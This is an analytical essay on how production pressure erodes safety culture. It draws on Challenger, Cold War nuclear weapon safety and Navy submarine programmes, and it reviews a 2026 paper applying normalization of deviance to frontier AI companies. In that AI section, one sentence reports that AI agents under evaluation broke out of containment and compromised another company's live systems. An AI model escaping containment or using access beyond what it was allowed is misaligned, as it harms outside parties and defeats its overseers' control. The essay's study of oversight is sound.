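# Military pressure and safety culture in frontier AI development

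## Safety culture and the norms that frontier AI developers adopted

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Between 2018 and 2024, several of these companies adopted safety practices that no law required. They ruled out some uses of their models, tested new models for dangerous abilities before release, let a few outsiders check the results, and promised to hold a model back if its safeguards were not ready. They were also competing hard for customers. By 2025 these included the US Department of Defense, which wanted the technology quickly.

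Since the 1970s, sociologists and engineers have studied what happens to caution in organisations under that kind of pressure, mostly by analysing accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI companies.

Safety culture means the shared habits and rules by which an organisation puts safety ahead of output and schedule. The nuclear industry popularised the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Production pressure from schedules, rivals or customers works against safety culture by making safety work look like an obstacle. Every organisation that produces anything faces some of this pressure, so its presence at an AI company proves little on its own.

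Pressure often works by shifting the burden of proof from the people who want to proceed to the people who want to wait, who must then show that proceeding is unsafe. When evidence is thin, whoever carries the burden tends to lose, so this shift can settle a decision even if no written rule changes. The usual defence is independent oversight, in which the people who check the work do not answer to those responsible for delivery.

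Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept departures from a safety rule because no disaster has followed yet. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts how she arrived at the idea while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A seal in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The primary ring held back the hot gas, and the secondary ring was there in case the primary leaked. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

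The designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. In its June 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced, flight by flight, how NASA and Thiokol abandoned that expectation.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring, the deepest ever seen in a joint between segments | Left it out of the top-level readiness review for the next flight |
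| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in one segment joint and one nozzle joint | Calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches, noted that a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, and flew on |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Trouble in four joints after the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Warned that it could happen again and called the condition acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on a nozzle ring, against a predicted maximum of 0.070 | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it six times running |

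Most of these decisions look defensible one at a time, but the tolerable depth of erosion had been zero before the flights began. NASA and Thiokol set a higher limit only after they had found damage, and each safe return made the next approval easier. The margin after 41-B was 0.005 inches, or about five percent. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, later described the margin as a factor of two and a half, because a newer test had shown a ring sealing with 0.125 inches missing. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, called the reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette".

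Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to see whether the rings sealed, but this safety check may have made things worse. Engineers at both Thiokol and Marshall came to suspect that the air was punching holes in the putty that shielded the rings. At the lower test pressures of the first nine flights, inspectors found damage in one segment joint. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, they found damage on more than half of the missions.

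Cold was another problem, because cold rubber is stiff and seals slowly. On the night before the launch, the managers looked at temperature only across the flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals a clear pattern, with damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder and on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer.

The forecast for the morning of January 28 was about 26°F. The Presidential Commission used participants' testimony to reconstruct the teleconference held the evening before. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He admitted saying something that evening about waiting until April, but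 doubted that it was transmitted over the line.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with their managers until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers. At around 11 p.m. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launch. NASA asked for other views, but nobody on the call spoke.

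Boisjoly testified that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the Challenger launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal readiness review. Lund's testimony agrees: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He noticed the reversal only days later. Feynman pointed out that such proof was impossible. Five of the seals held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers had good grounds for doubt, but doubt was no longer enough to stop the launch.

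Independent oversight failed because the officials with the final say, including the launch director, never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Managers at Marshall had not told them because they regarded the matter as settled at their own level. The shuttle flew with its joints at about 31°F. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". The pressure that night came through a contract with a government agency that had a schedule to keep, and it did not depend on competition from a rival firm.

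### Mistake or gamble

One explanation for why experienced managers did this is that they knew the risk and took it to stay on schedule. Sociologists call this the amoral calculator model. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* says that the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits becomes amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it enough to produce intentional wrongdoing or harm. The Commission's findings could be read this way. The Los Angeles Times (1986) summarised them as showing that elementary rules were broken and safety programmes shrank at a time of "unrelenting pressure" for more flights.

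Vaughan started from the same view. She wanted a case of organisational misconduct for a comparative study, and NASA seemed to fit. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial "violations" against NASA's own procedures and found that all three complied. A launch constraint, for example, required an extra review but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was the signed record of that review. Feynman had been astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but they also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, because a 1981 NASA procedure required engineers to classify whatever risk remained.

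Vaughan argues that the disaster came from people conforming to their organisation's rules, and her explanation has three parts. First, managers and engineers together found damage, analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable, and the first such decision became a precedent for the rest (the production of culture). Second, they kept doing this because budget cuts and flight targets had made trading safety against cost and schedule look like ordinary engineering (the culture of production). Third, nobody intervened because information was lost as it moved up the organisation. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

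She also faults the Commission because, of the fifteen working engineers on the teleconference, it called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. The complaint is fair, although Boisjoly testified that not one person in the Utah room had spoken in favour of launching. Another of her corrections goes too far. She says the Commission misreported a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as condemning the joint design, when Ray had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. The Commission's chapter on the history of the joint gives Ray's wording correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, which Ray drafted for his superior's signature, calling Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

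The sociologist Peter Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but objected that showing people followed the rules does not show that they acted in good faith. On this point, he wrote, her argument "tends to assume what needs to be proven". She also had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where concern about the rings may have run deeper than the written record shows. This was true of at least one Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, who told the Commission that he had wanted to stop shipping motors until the joint was fixed but had not said so to the right people. Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's draft, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

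The two explanations probably apply to different periods. Vaughan's is stronger for 1981 to 1985. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves drawn up the charts that accepted the erosion, and they had once delayed an earlier launch for two months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the schedule always took priority. The night before the launch is less clear. Thiokol's managers overrode an explicit recommendation from their own engineers half an hour after a customer complained. Whether they knowingly gambled depends on what four men believed, and their later testimony that they made a calm judgment call is not enough to establish that.

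The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers gambled, NASA needed better managers, but if Vaughan is right, new people in the same posts would drift the same way. She ended her 1996 book with a warning that the old budget pressures were back. In 2003 falling foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and another crew of seven died. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the official report on that accident echoed the findings on Challenger. The second accident is some evidence for Vaughan's explanation, though not proof.

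### The 2026 paper on AI companies

In September 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea systematically to AI companies. It argues that the organisations building AI may be predisposed to drift toward failure, however capable their systems become and however sincere their staff are. It draws on four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight.

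The evidence for these mechanisms comes from three disasters. Challenger illustrates production pressure and false assurance. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, and what they knew never reached the people who could have acted on it. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled its engineers' objections.

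The paper then examines AI development for each mechanism. It describes pressure from the commercial race and from the rivalry between the United States and China. It also describes false assurance, in which a model passes its benchmarks and causes no visible harm, and this lowers the bar for its successor. Safety teams work apart from the product teams and executives who decide on releases. Developers write, run and enforce the policies that are supposed to constrain them, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft. This last comparison is the most convincing, since anyone can read the policies and see who decides.

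Other parts of the comparison have less evidence behind them. The paper describes the shift in the burden of proof at AI companies as structurally identical to the one at NASA, and cites four works in support. Three of them date from 2014 to 2018, before any developer had a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, so they can hardly show how companies make release decisions today. The evidence for Challenger, by contrast, includes sworn testimony from the man who changed his vote. The paper also says that AI development combines mechanisms that appeared one at a time in the older cases, but its own account of Challenger already includes two.

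Their most concrete AI evidence is an incident that OpenAI itself reported. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke out of containment and compromised live systems at another company, Hugging Face. That is a serious warning sign, roughly comparable to the first eroded space shuttle O-ring in 1981. Normalization would show in how OpenAI responded to later incidents of this kind.

The larger problem is how Barkett and colleagues chose their cases. They looked for rich records, and the richest come from inquiries into catastrophes, so all three cases end in disaster. They concede that the cases can show how drift works, "not how often". Estimating its frequency would also require studying organisations that faced similar pressure and did not fail, or that drifted and recovered. The US Navy's submarine force after 1963 is a candidate. The managers on the Challenger teleconference made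 a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damage. The paper also cites a review of thirty-three studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, but those studies had set out to apply the concept, so the selection problem remains.

For these reasons, the paper is best treated as a source of hypotheses, though it may still be right. According to the paper itself, the departures of safety researchers and the rewritten policies are consistent with either drift or organisations learning under difficult conditions.

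### Four norms

To judge whether AI developers have drifted, it helps to know what they promised. NASA had thousands of pages of procedure, while the AI companies started with almost none and wrote their own rules. Most of those rules fall under four norms.

The oldest of these norms is a limit on what customers may do with a model. Google's principles of June 2018 ruled out weapons work, and OpenAI and Anthropic later put their own limits into the usage policies that bind their customers.

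Developers next adopted testing before release. OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months while watching for misuse. In July 2023, seven US companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, then revised it in April 2025. Such documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, link particular dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards.

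Independent oversight was more limited. The companies' July 2023 promise included some testing by outside experts, and that November the British government set up an institute to examine frontier models, with the developers' cooperation. Neither step gave an outsider the power to stop a release.

Willingness to delay is the hardest norm to honour. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

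Limits on use are different from testing standards, though people often conflate them, especially when a company drops a ban on military work. A limit on use rules out certain purposes however well the model performs, while a testing standard concerns performance, whatever the purpose. A developer can lift its ban on weapons work and still require a year of trials before anyone relies on the product, or keep the ban and rush out a chatbot that nobody has examined. Dropping a ban therefore does not prove that testing has slackened. It does create a need for new tests, because a company has little reason to write tests for a use that it forbids, but whether anyone does that work is a separate question.

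### Four questions for a change of rules

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell learning from normalization. If a company is learning, changes to its policies should follow new safety information. If it is drifting, they should follow competitive events. This is a sensible start, but rivals now release models so often that almost any revision comes soon after one. The direction of a change is no sure guide either. The authors expect learning to qualify or strengthen thresholds, yet a company may also learn that a rule was useless and drop it. Each change needs a closer look, and four questions do most of the work:

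1. Which norm moved? A company may give up a limit on use and leave its tests alone, or keep every test and shorten the time for them.
2. Who pushed? It may have been a rival, a military customer, or the staff who had to run the old rule and found it unworkable. Barkett and colleagues admit that they partly conflate companies with states, and this question pulls the two apart.
3. Did evidence come before the change, and did it concern the hazard that the rule was there to control?
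4. Did an independent check survive, in the hands of someone who could still say no?

The six waivers before Challenger illustrate these questions. The norm that changed was willingness to delay, and the pressure came from the flight schedule. A Marshall booster manager told Vaughan that the rising launch rate was overloading his office with paperwork. The third question, about evidence, is harder to answer because NASA did have some. In new tests, damaged rings still sealed, which could support a looser limit on erosion. But according to Mulloy's testimony to the Commission, the full-scale tests of damaged rings were run at ambient temperature. For cold conditions, he could cite two tests of a ring at 30°F, done in a laboratory fixture rather than a real joint. The two most senior shuttle officials and the launch director could not act as an independent check, because they did not know that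 there was a constraint to waive.

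## Nuclear weapons: safety devices against readiness, 1950s to 1990

A nuclear weapon must go off whenever the right person orders it, and at no other time. The journalist Eric Schlosser, whose history *Command and Control* appeared in 2013, described the requirement in roughly those words. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) adds that the two demands can conflict directly. Weapons engineers call this the always/never problem. Each safety device adds a part that could fail when the weapon is needed. A lock that stops a saboteur can also stop a legitimate crew, and a switch that stays open in a crash might stay open over the target.

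Accidental nuclear explosions were fairly easy to prevent with the earliest American bombs. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until shortly before use, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive but not a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the armed forces began to receive sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear material built in. These suited Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range nuclear force, which wanted some of its bombers armed and ready at all times.

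Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) record how officials judged the risk of an accident. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon had four separate control mechanisms. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. He warned that a crash could scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion.

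Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons' arming and safety systems, was less confident than the Joint Chiefs. The physicist Carl Carlson, who seems to have drafted its 1959 safety study, called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He thought designers had to give up some safety to make a useful weapon. He also saw that an accident could damage readiness, because the public and allied governments might then demand limits on the weapons.

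General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, wrote that same month in favour of a balance between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". He disliked, among other things, the lanyards that let a crew pull a bomb's safing pins from the cockpit. His objection was operational, but acting on it would also have improved safety, as the Goldsboro accident showed two years later.

Some of the resistance came from pride. Sandia had developed sensors, which its staff called "goofproofers", that completed a warhead's arming circuits only when they detected the conditions of a real flight. Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The National Security Archive (2022) recounts the exchange from a Sandia history.

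### Goldsboro, January 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Sandia's investigators, and a later review that Wellerstein quotes, reconstructed what happened to the more dangerous of the two:

1. The bomb bay twisted as the aircraft came apart, and the lanyard pulled the safing pin from the bomb's generator. Nobody in the crew had touched it.
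2. The bomb fell out, which pulled a cable free, and the generator began to supply power.
3. Pressure switches, which sense altitude, operated as they would on a bombing run.
4. The parachute opened, and a timer ran.
5. The low-voltage and high-voltage batteries came on.
6. The bomb hit the ground, and a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

One safety device on the first bomb, the arm/safe switch, had not operated because nobody had sent the 28-volt signal it needed from the cockpit. The bomb landed almost intact. The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so its timer never turned on the high-voltage battery. The impact rotated that bomb's arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts.

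In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, an engineer says some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say every switch but one had operated. But the film also mentions some thirty other incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated by accident. Eight years after the crash, Sandia scientist Parker Jones wrote in a memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, he also judged that the bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert.

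The Joint Chiefs had been reassured by four safety mechanisms, but the accident showed that several mechanisms add little protection if one event can trigger most of them. Once the pin was out, the generator, pressure switches, timer and batteries all responded to the bomb's real fall from an aircraft. Only the cockpit signal depended on somebody's decision to use the weapon.

A programme to remove the lanyards was already under way, and the investigators urged the Air Force to speed it up. At a meeting in January 1963, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, cited the crash and another in Texas as a reason not to let commanders use nuclear weapons without the President's approval. He said a nuclear explosion had been avoided "by the slightest margin of chance", but the Air Force continued to fly armed bombers.

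### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

Airborne alert meant keeping nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966 one of them collided with its refuelling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven crew members. Conventional explosive in some of the B-52's bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the countryside. Another bomb lay in the Mediterranean for months, during which Air Force press officers spoke of "the thing that is not a bomb" because they had orders not to confirm that nuclear weapons were involved.

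In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. One crew member died, and all four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris. Strauss had described such contamination ten years earlier. The Pentagon then ended the flights, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

That decision probably did more for safety than any single device. By 1990 no American weapon had had another accident that dispersed plutonium. The decision also reduced readiness less in 1968 than it would have in 1961, because the Air Force by then had about a thousand Minuteman missiles in underground silos and depended less on bombers in the air.

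Coded locks addressed a different danger, that someone would use a weapon without orders. In October 1961 Sandia recommended them along with a rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon. The locks, known as permissive action links, went first to weapons in Europe. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that SAC had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, SAC gave up the protection the locks were meant to provide, but his recollection and a denial decades later do not settle the matter.

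### From warning to repair, 1968 to 1990

After the Thule accident, the Pentagon set numerical limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired its liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million for each accident.

Sandia's engineers then burned and crushed components to study what accidents do to a weapon. They found that fire could alter a weapon's circuits. Solder melts and runs, and a charred circuit board can conduct electricity, so current may reach a detonator by an unintended path. The engineers could not calculate the risk for the older weapons, and a formal review in the mid-1970s concluded that there was no analytical way to show how unsafe a given weapon was.

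By 1972 they had a remedy called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It encloses the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two "strong links" in series. One responds to a coded input from the operator and the other to the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so two independent ones would both fail in fewer than one in a million, which met Walske's limit. The barrier also encloses a "weak link", such as a capacitor, that the weapon needs to detonate. It breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before the strong links fail.

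Installing this in existing bombs took far longer than inventing it. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, reviewed the stockpile within months and concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives most of the dates for what followed.

| Date | Warning or decision | Result |
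|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | Peurifoy's side proposes retrofits to Sandia's senior managers | Two vice presidents argue against them and prevail |
| November 1974 | Glenn Fowler, Peurifoy's superior, writes to the Atomic Energy Commission asking for seven weapon types to be retired or refitted | A joint study of the whole stockpile begins in 1975 |
| 1979 | The Pentagon accepts, in principle, recommendations from further Sandia studies | The first modifications to existing weapons begin in 1984 |
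| February 1988 | Peurifoy invites the council that oversees nuclear weapons to a briefing on the older ones | No reply |
| June 1990 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney takes one missile of particular concern, the SRAM-A, off alert bombers | He makes the ban permanent in December |

Cheney gave his order fifteen and a half years after Fowler's letter. Fowler had also asked the government to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and to keep the suspect bombs off quick-reaction alert until they were repaired, except where national security absolutely required it. Taking the bombs off alert would have reduced the danger immediately, before any new hardware was ready.

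### Why the repairs took so long

The first refusal to retrofit the old weapons came from inside Sandia and did not require pressure from the military. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, said that a retrofit would imply the laboratory's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

Officials in Washington asked for detailed studies of each weapon, and Peurifoy's colleagues responded with an exhibit of hardware damaged in fires and accidents, which became known as the Burned-Board Briefing. Donald Cotter, who had taken over Walske's committee, and General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission reacted angrily. By 1990 some 5,000 people had attended the briefing. When the formal review could not establish how unsafe the weapons were, senior officials decided they could do more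 studies and improve the stockpile gradually, since no accidental detonation had occurred. This reasoning is close to normalization of deviance. Sandia's experts found the decision disturbing and prepared new studies of which weapons to retire or modify, naming four as urgent.

The armed services had more substantial reasons too. Deterrence depended on weapons that would work at short notice, and improving old weapons competed for money with producing new ones. The services also complained that the safety standards did not take their strict handling precautions into account. This was fair, since the end of airborne alert had shown how much operations affect safety. Pentagon policy in 1984 called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put operational requirements first.

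In 1983 the government chose a conventional explosive for the W88 warhead of the Trident II missile, although engineers had developed an insensitive explosive that almost never detonates in a crash or fire. The insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the Navy would have had to accept somewhat smaller explosions, a range perhaps 10 percent shorter, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety gain minor because the Navy handled its missiles far from other people. This was a considered trade-off, unlike leaving old bombs unmodified while one study followed another.

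Stevens worked at Sandia for three decades and was Peurifoy's ally, and he admits that the events can be interpreted in more than one way. The National Security Archive cautions that a complete history would need more from the military commands. Stevens's dates are more reliable than his judgments of motive, and many of the dates also appear in independent reports.

### The SRAM-A and the Drell panel

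The SRAM-A was a short-range missile carried by B-52s on ground alert, which were parked near runways with their weapons loaded. Engineers feared a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber. In 1988 a review panel led by Gordon Moe, a defence contractor working for the Energy Department (the Atomic Energy Commission's successor in weapons work), concluded that "attention to safety has waned". Early the next year Sandia's president wrote a letter about the missile, but he softened it and sent it to a less senior official to protect the laboratory's relations with the department, and he got no answer.

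The deadlock ended partly by chance. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the issue with the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins. Moe then briefed Watkins and Cheney. Peurifoy nearly missed the meeting because his immediate superior would not approve his travel.

A new safety committee ordered another study of the missile. A Pentagon official had written the study's terms, which required specific probabilities, although the Energy Department's representative on an earlier review had already judged the missile unsafe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May that all the weapons were safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories gave testimony that undercut this claim. The Washington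 Post reported the dispute within days, and in June Cheney took the missile off alert. The study, which was supposed to inform that decision, concluded in July and also found that the missile was not safe enough.

That summer Congress appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole stockpile. The House Armed Services Committee published the physicists' report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, in December 1990. Only 52 percent of American weapons had the modern electrical protection that Sandia had developed in 1972, and only 25 percent had insensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely than earlier calculations had suggested.

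The panel wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that in a dispute those responsible would have to prove a system safe "rather than being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe". It found little independent oversight. The service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members belonged or reported to that service. The panel proposed "red teams" of experts who had not worked on the weapon and who could take unresolved objections directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

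The panel also praised the services' professionalism and the speed with which officials had dealt with a serious fault in nuclear artillery shells. In Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, a defence minister noted that all three members had testified that American nuclear weapons were safe. Their testimony is compatible with their report if "safe" means that an accidental nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but it does not mean that the older weapons met the standard set in 1968.

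The Cold War was also ending. The panel argued that military requirements had changed and that safety could now have more weight. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, retiring old weapons later resolved much of what had worried the panel. The engineering case for change had existed since 1974. By 1990 there was also public attention, new officials, and much less need for bombers on alert. The history does not show which of these mattered most.

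### Two theories and a clean record

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small faults combine in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Researchers such as Todd La Porte had studied organisations with excellent safety records, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and emphasised what prevents accidents, namely leaders who put safety first, backups for failed parts, staff on the spot with authority to act, and learning from errors.

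Sagan studied nuclear weapons, which looked like a good case for La Porte's side because there had been no accidental detonation and no accidental war. His choice avoids the main weakness of Barkett and colleagues' paper on AI companies, which is that it covers only disasters. Sagan looked for near misses behind the good record and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. A wiring fault at a base in Wisconsin turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

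Sagan used Thule as an example of a backup that created a new hazard. The base housed a radar station for detecting Soviet missiles, and SAC kept a B-52 flying nearby so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. The B-52 that crashed was flying this mission. If one of its bombs had exploded near the base, headquarters would have lost contact with the station and the aircraft at the same time, and could have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

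Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better. He also found that the organisations learned less from their near misses than La Porte's theory would predict, partly because people had reasons to play them down. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that he and his colleagues had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. The near misses are consistent with both views, since the runway incident is evidence that the system had dangerous faults and that an officer had the authority and sense to stop them in time.

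The optimists' strongest evidence is that no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. Suppose there were thirty serious accidents, close to the Pentagon's own count for 1950 to 1980, and each had the same independent chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion. The chance that none of them would is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches almost one in ten. The record is therefore good evidence that accidents do not usually cause nuclear explosions, but at 95 percent confidence it rules out only a risk higher than about 10 percent per accident. Showing by experience alone that the risk is below one in a million, at the same level of confidence, would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

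Even that overstates the evidence, because several of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear capsules. The House Armed Services Committee's panel accepted that nobody could confirm such small risks for every contingency, and recommended finding and removing the largest dangers. The roughly thirty inadvertent operations of the Goldsboro switch were more useful for finding those dangers than the clean record was, because that switch was the only device that had not failed at Goldsboro.

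## The US Navy: submarines after 1963 and surface ships before 2017

The US Navy has had two very different safety systems. After losing the nuclear submarine USS Thresher in April 1963, it wrote strict new rules for submarines. In the summer of 2017, two of its destroyers, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and seventeen sailors died. Submarine and destroyer crews answered to the same political leaders and faced the same demand for ships at sea.

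But the two records concern different dangers. The submarine rules are about flooding, while the destroyers' crews made mistakes in steering and keeping watch. Submariners have made such mistakes too. In 2001 USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship, the Ehime Maru, and killed nine people. The rules that followed Thresher do not cover that kind of accident. Accident counts are therefore a poor way to compare the two records, and it is more useful to ask what each part of the Navy did when a ship had not met a safety requirement and commanders wanted it at sea.

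### The loss of Thresher

The submarine Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, with 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians aboard. Nobody knows exactly what failed. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) contains the Navy's best reconstruction. Sullivan, who was then in charge of the technical requirements for submarine safety, gave the statement to a House committee in the year that NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia.

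Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During her last shipyard visit, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the understanding that the work would not delay the ship. About 14 percent of those joints were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints. One or more of them probably burst in the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Spray shorted the electrical systems, the reactor shut down, and Thresher lost propulsion. The crew's last resort was to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them.

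The Navy had evidence of a serious fault before the dive, but it left more than 2,800 joints unexamined because testing was not allowed to delay the ship.

### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines, and within two months it created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). Until then, the Navy had no real doctrine for submarine safety, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees the design and construction of Navy ships.

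SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the parts that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. A set of drawings marks these parts, and the Navy calls the line around them the certification boundary. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE is not concerned with whether a submarine can carry out its mission.

All work inside the boundary needs documentary proof, such as records of welds and pressure tests signed by the worker responsible. Without it, Sullivan said, "there is no basis for certification, no matter who did the work". The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want the submarine to sail. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must again record and sign for the work and the tests that follow.

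Three offices take part in each certification. A programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, assembles the case. An engineering authority sets the technical requirements and alone can approve a departure from them. A safety and quality office audits the work. The manager presents the case to a senior official with the other two present, and any participant can stop the process until their objection is resolved. Thiokol's engineers had no such power on the Challenger teleconference and could only try to persuade their own managers. SUBSAFE's independence is still limited, because all three offices belong to the Navy and the safety office sits in the directorate whose head certifies submarines after major overhauls.

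Auditors examine every submarine at the end of construction and of each major overhaul. They also visit the shipyards, engineering offices, fleet and headquarters to check how people work.

### Scorpion and the record since 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen more by the time Sullivan testified, but it lost only one. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who chaired the programme's oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, wrote that the programme lost no certified submarine in its first fifty years. Luck is a poor explanation for so large a drop, but better design probably accounts for some of it, since the earlier average includes the primitive submarines of the First World War.

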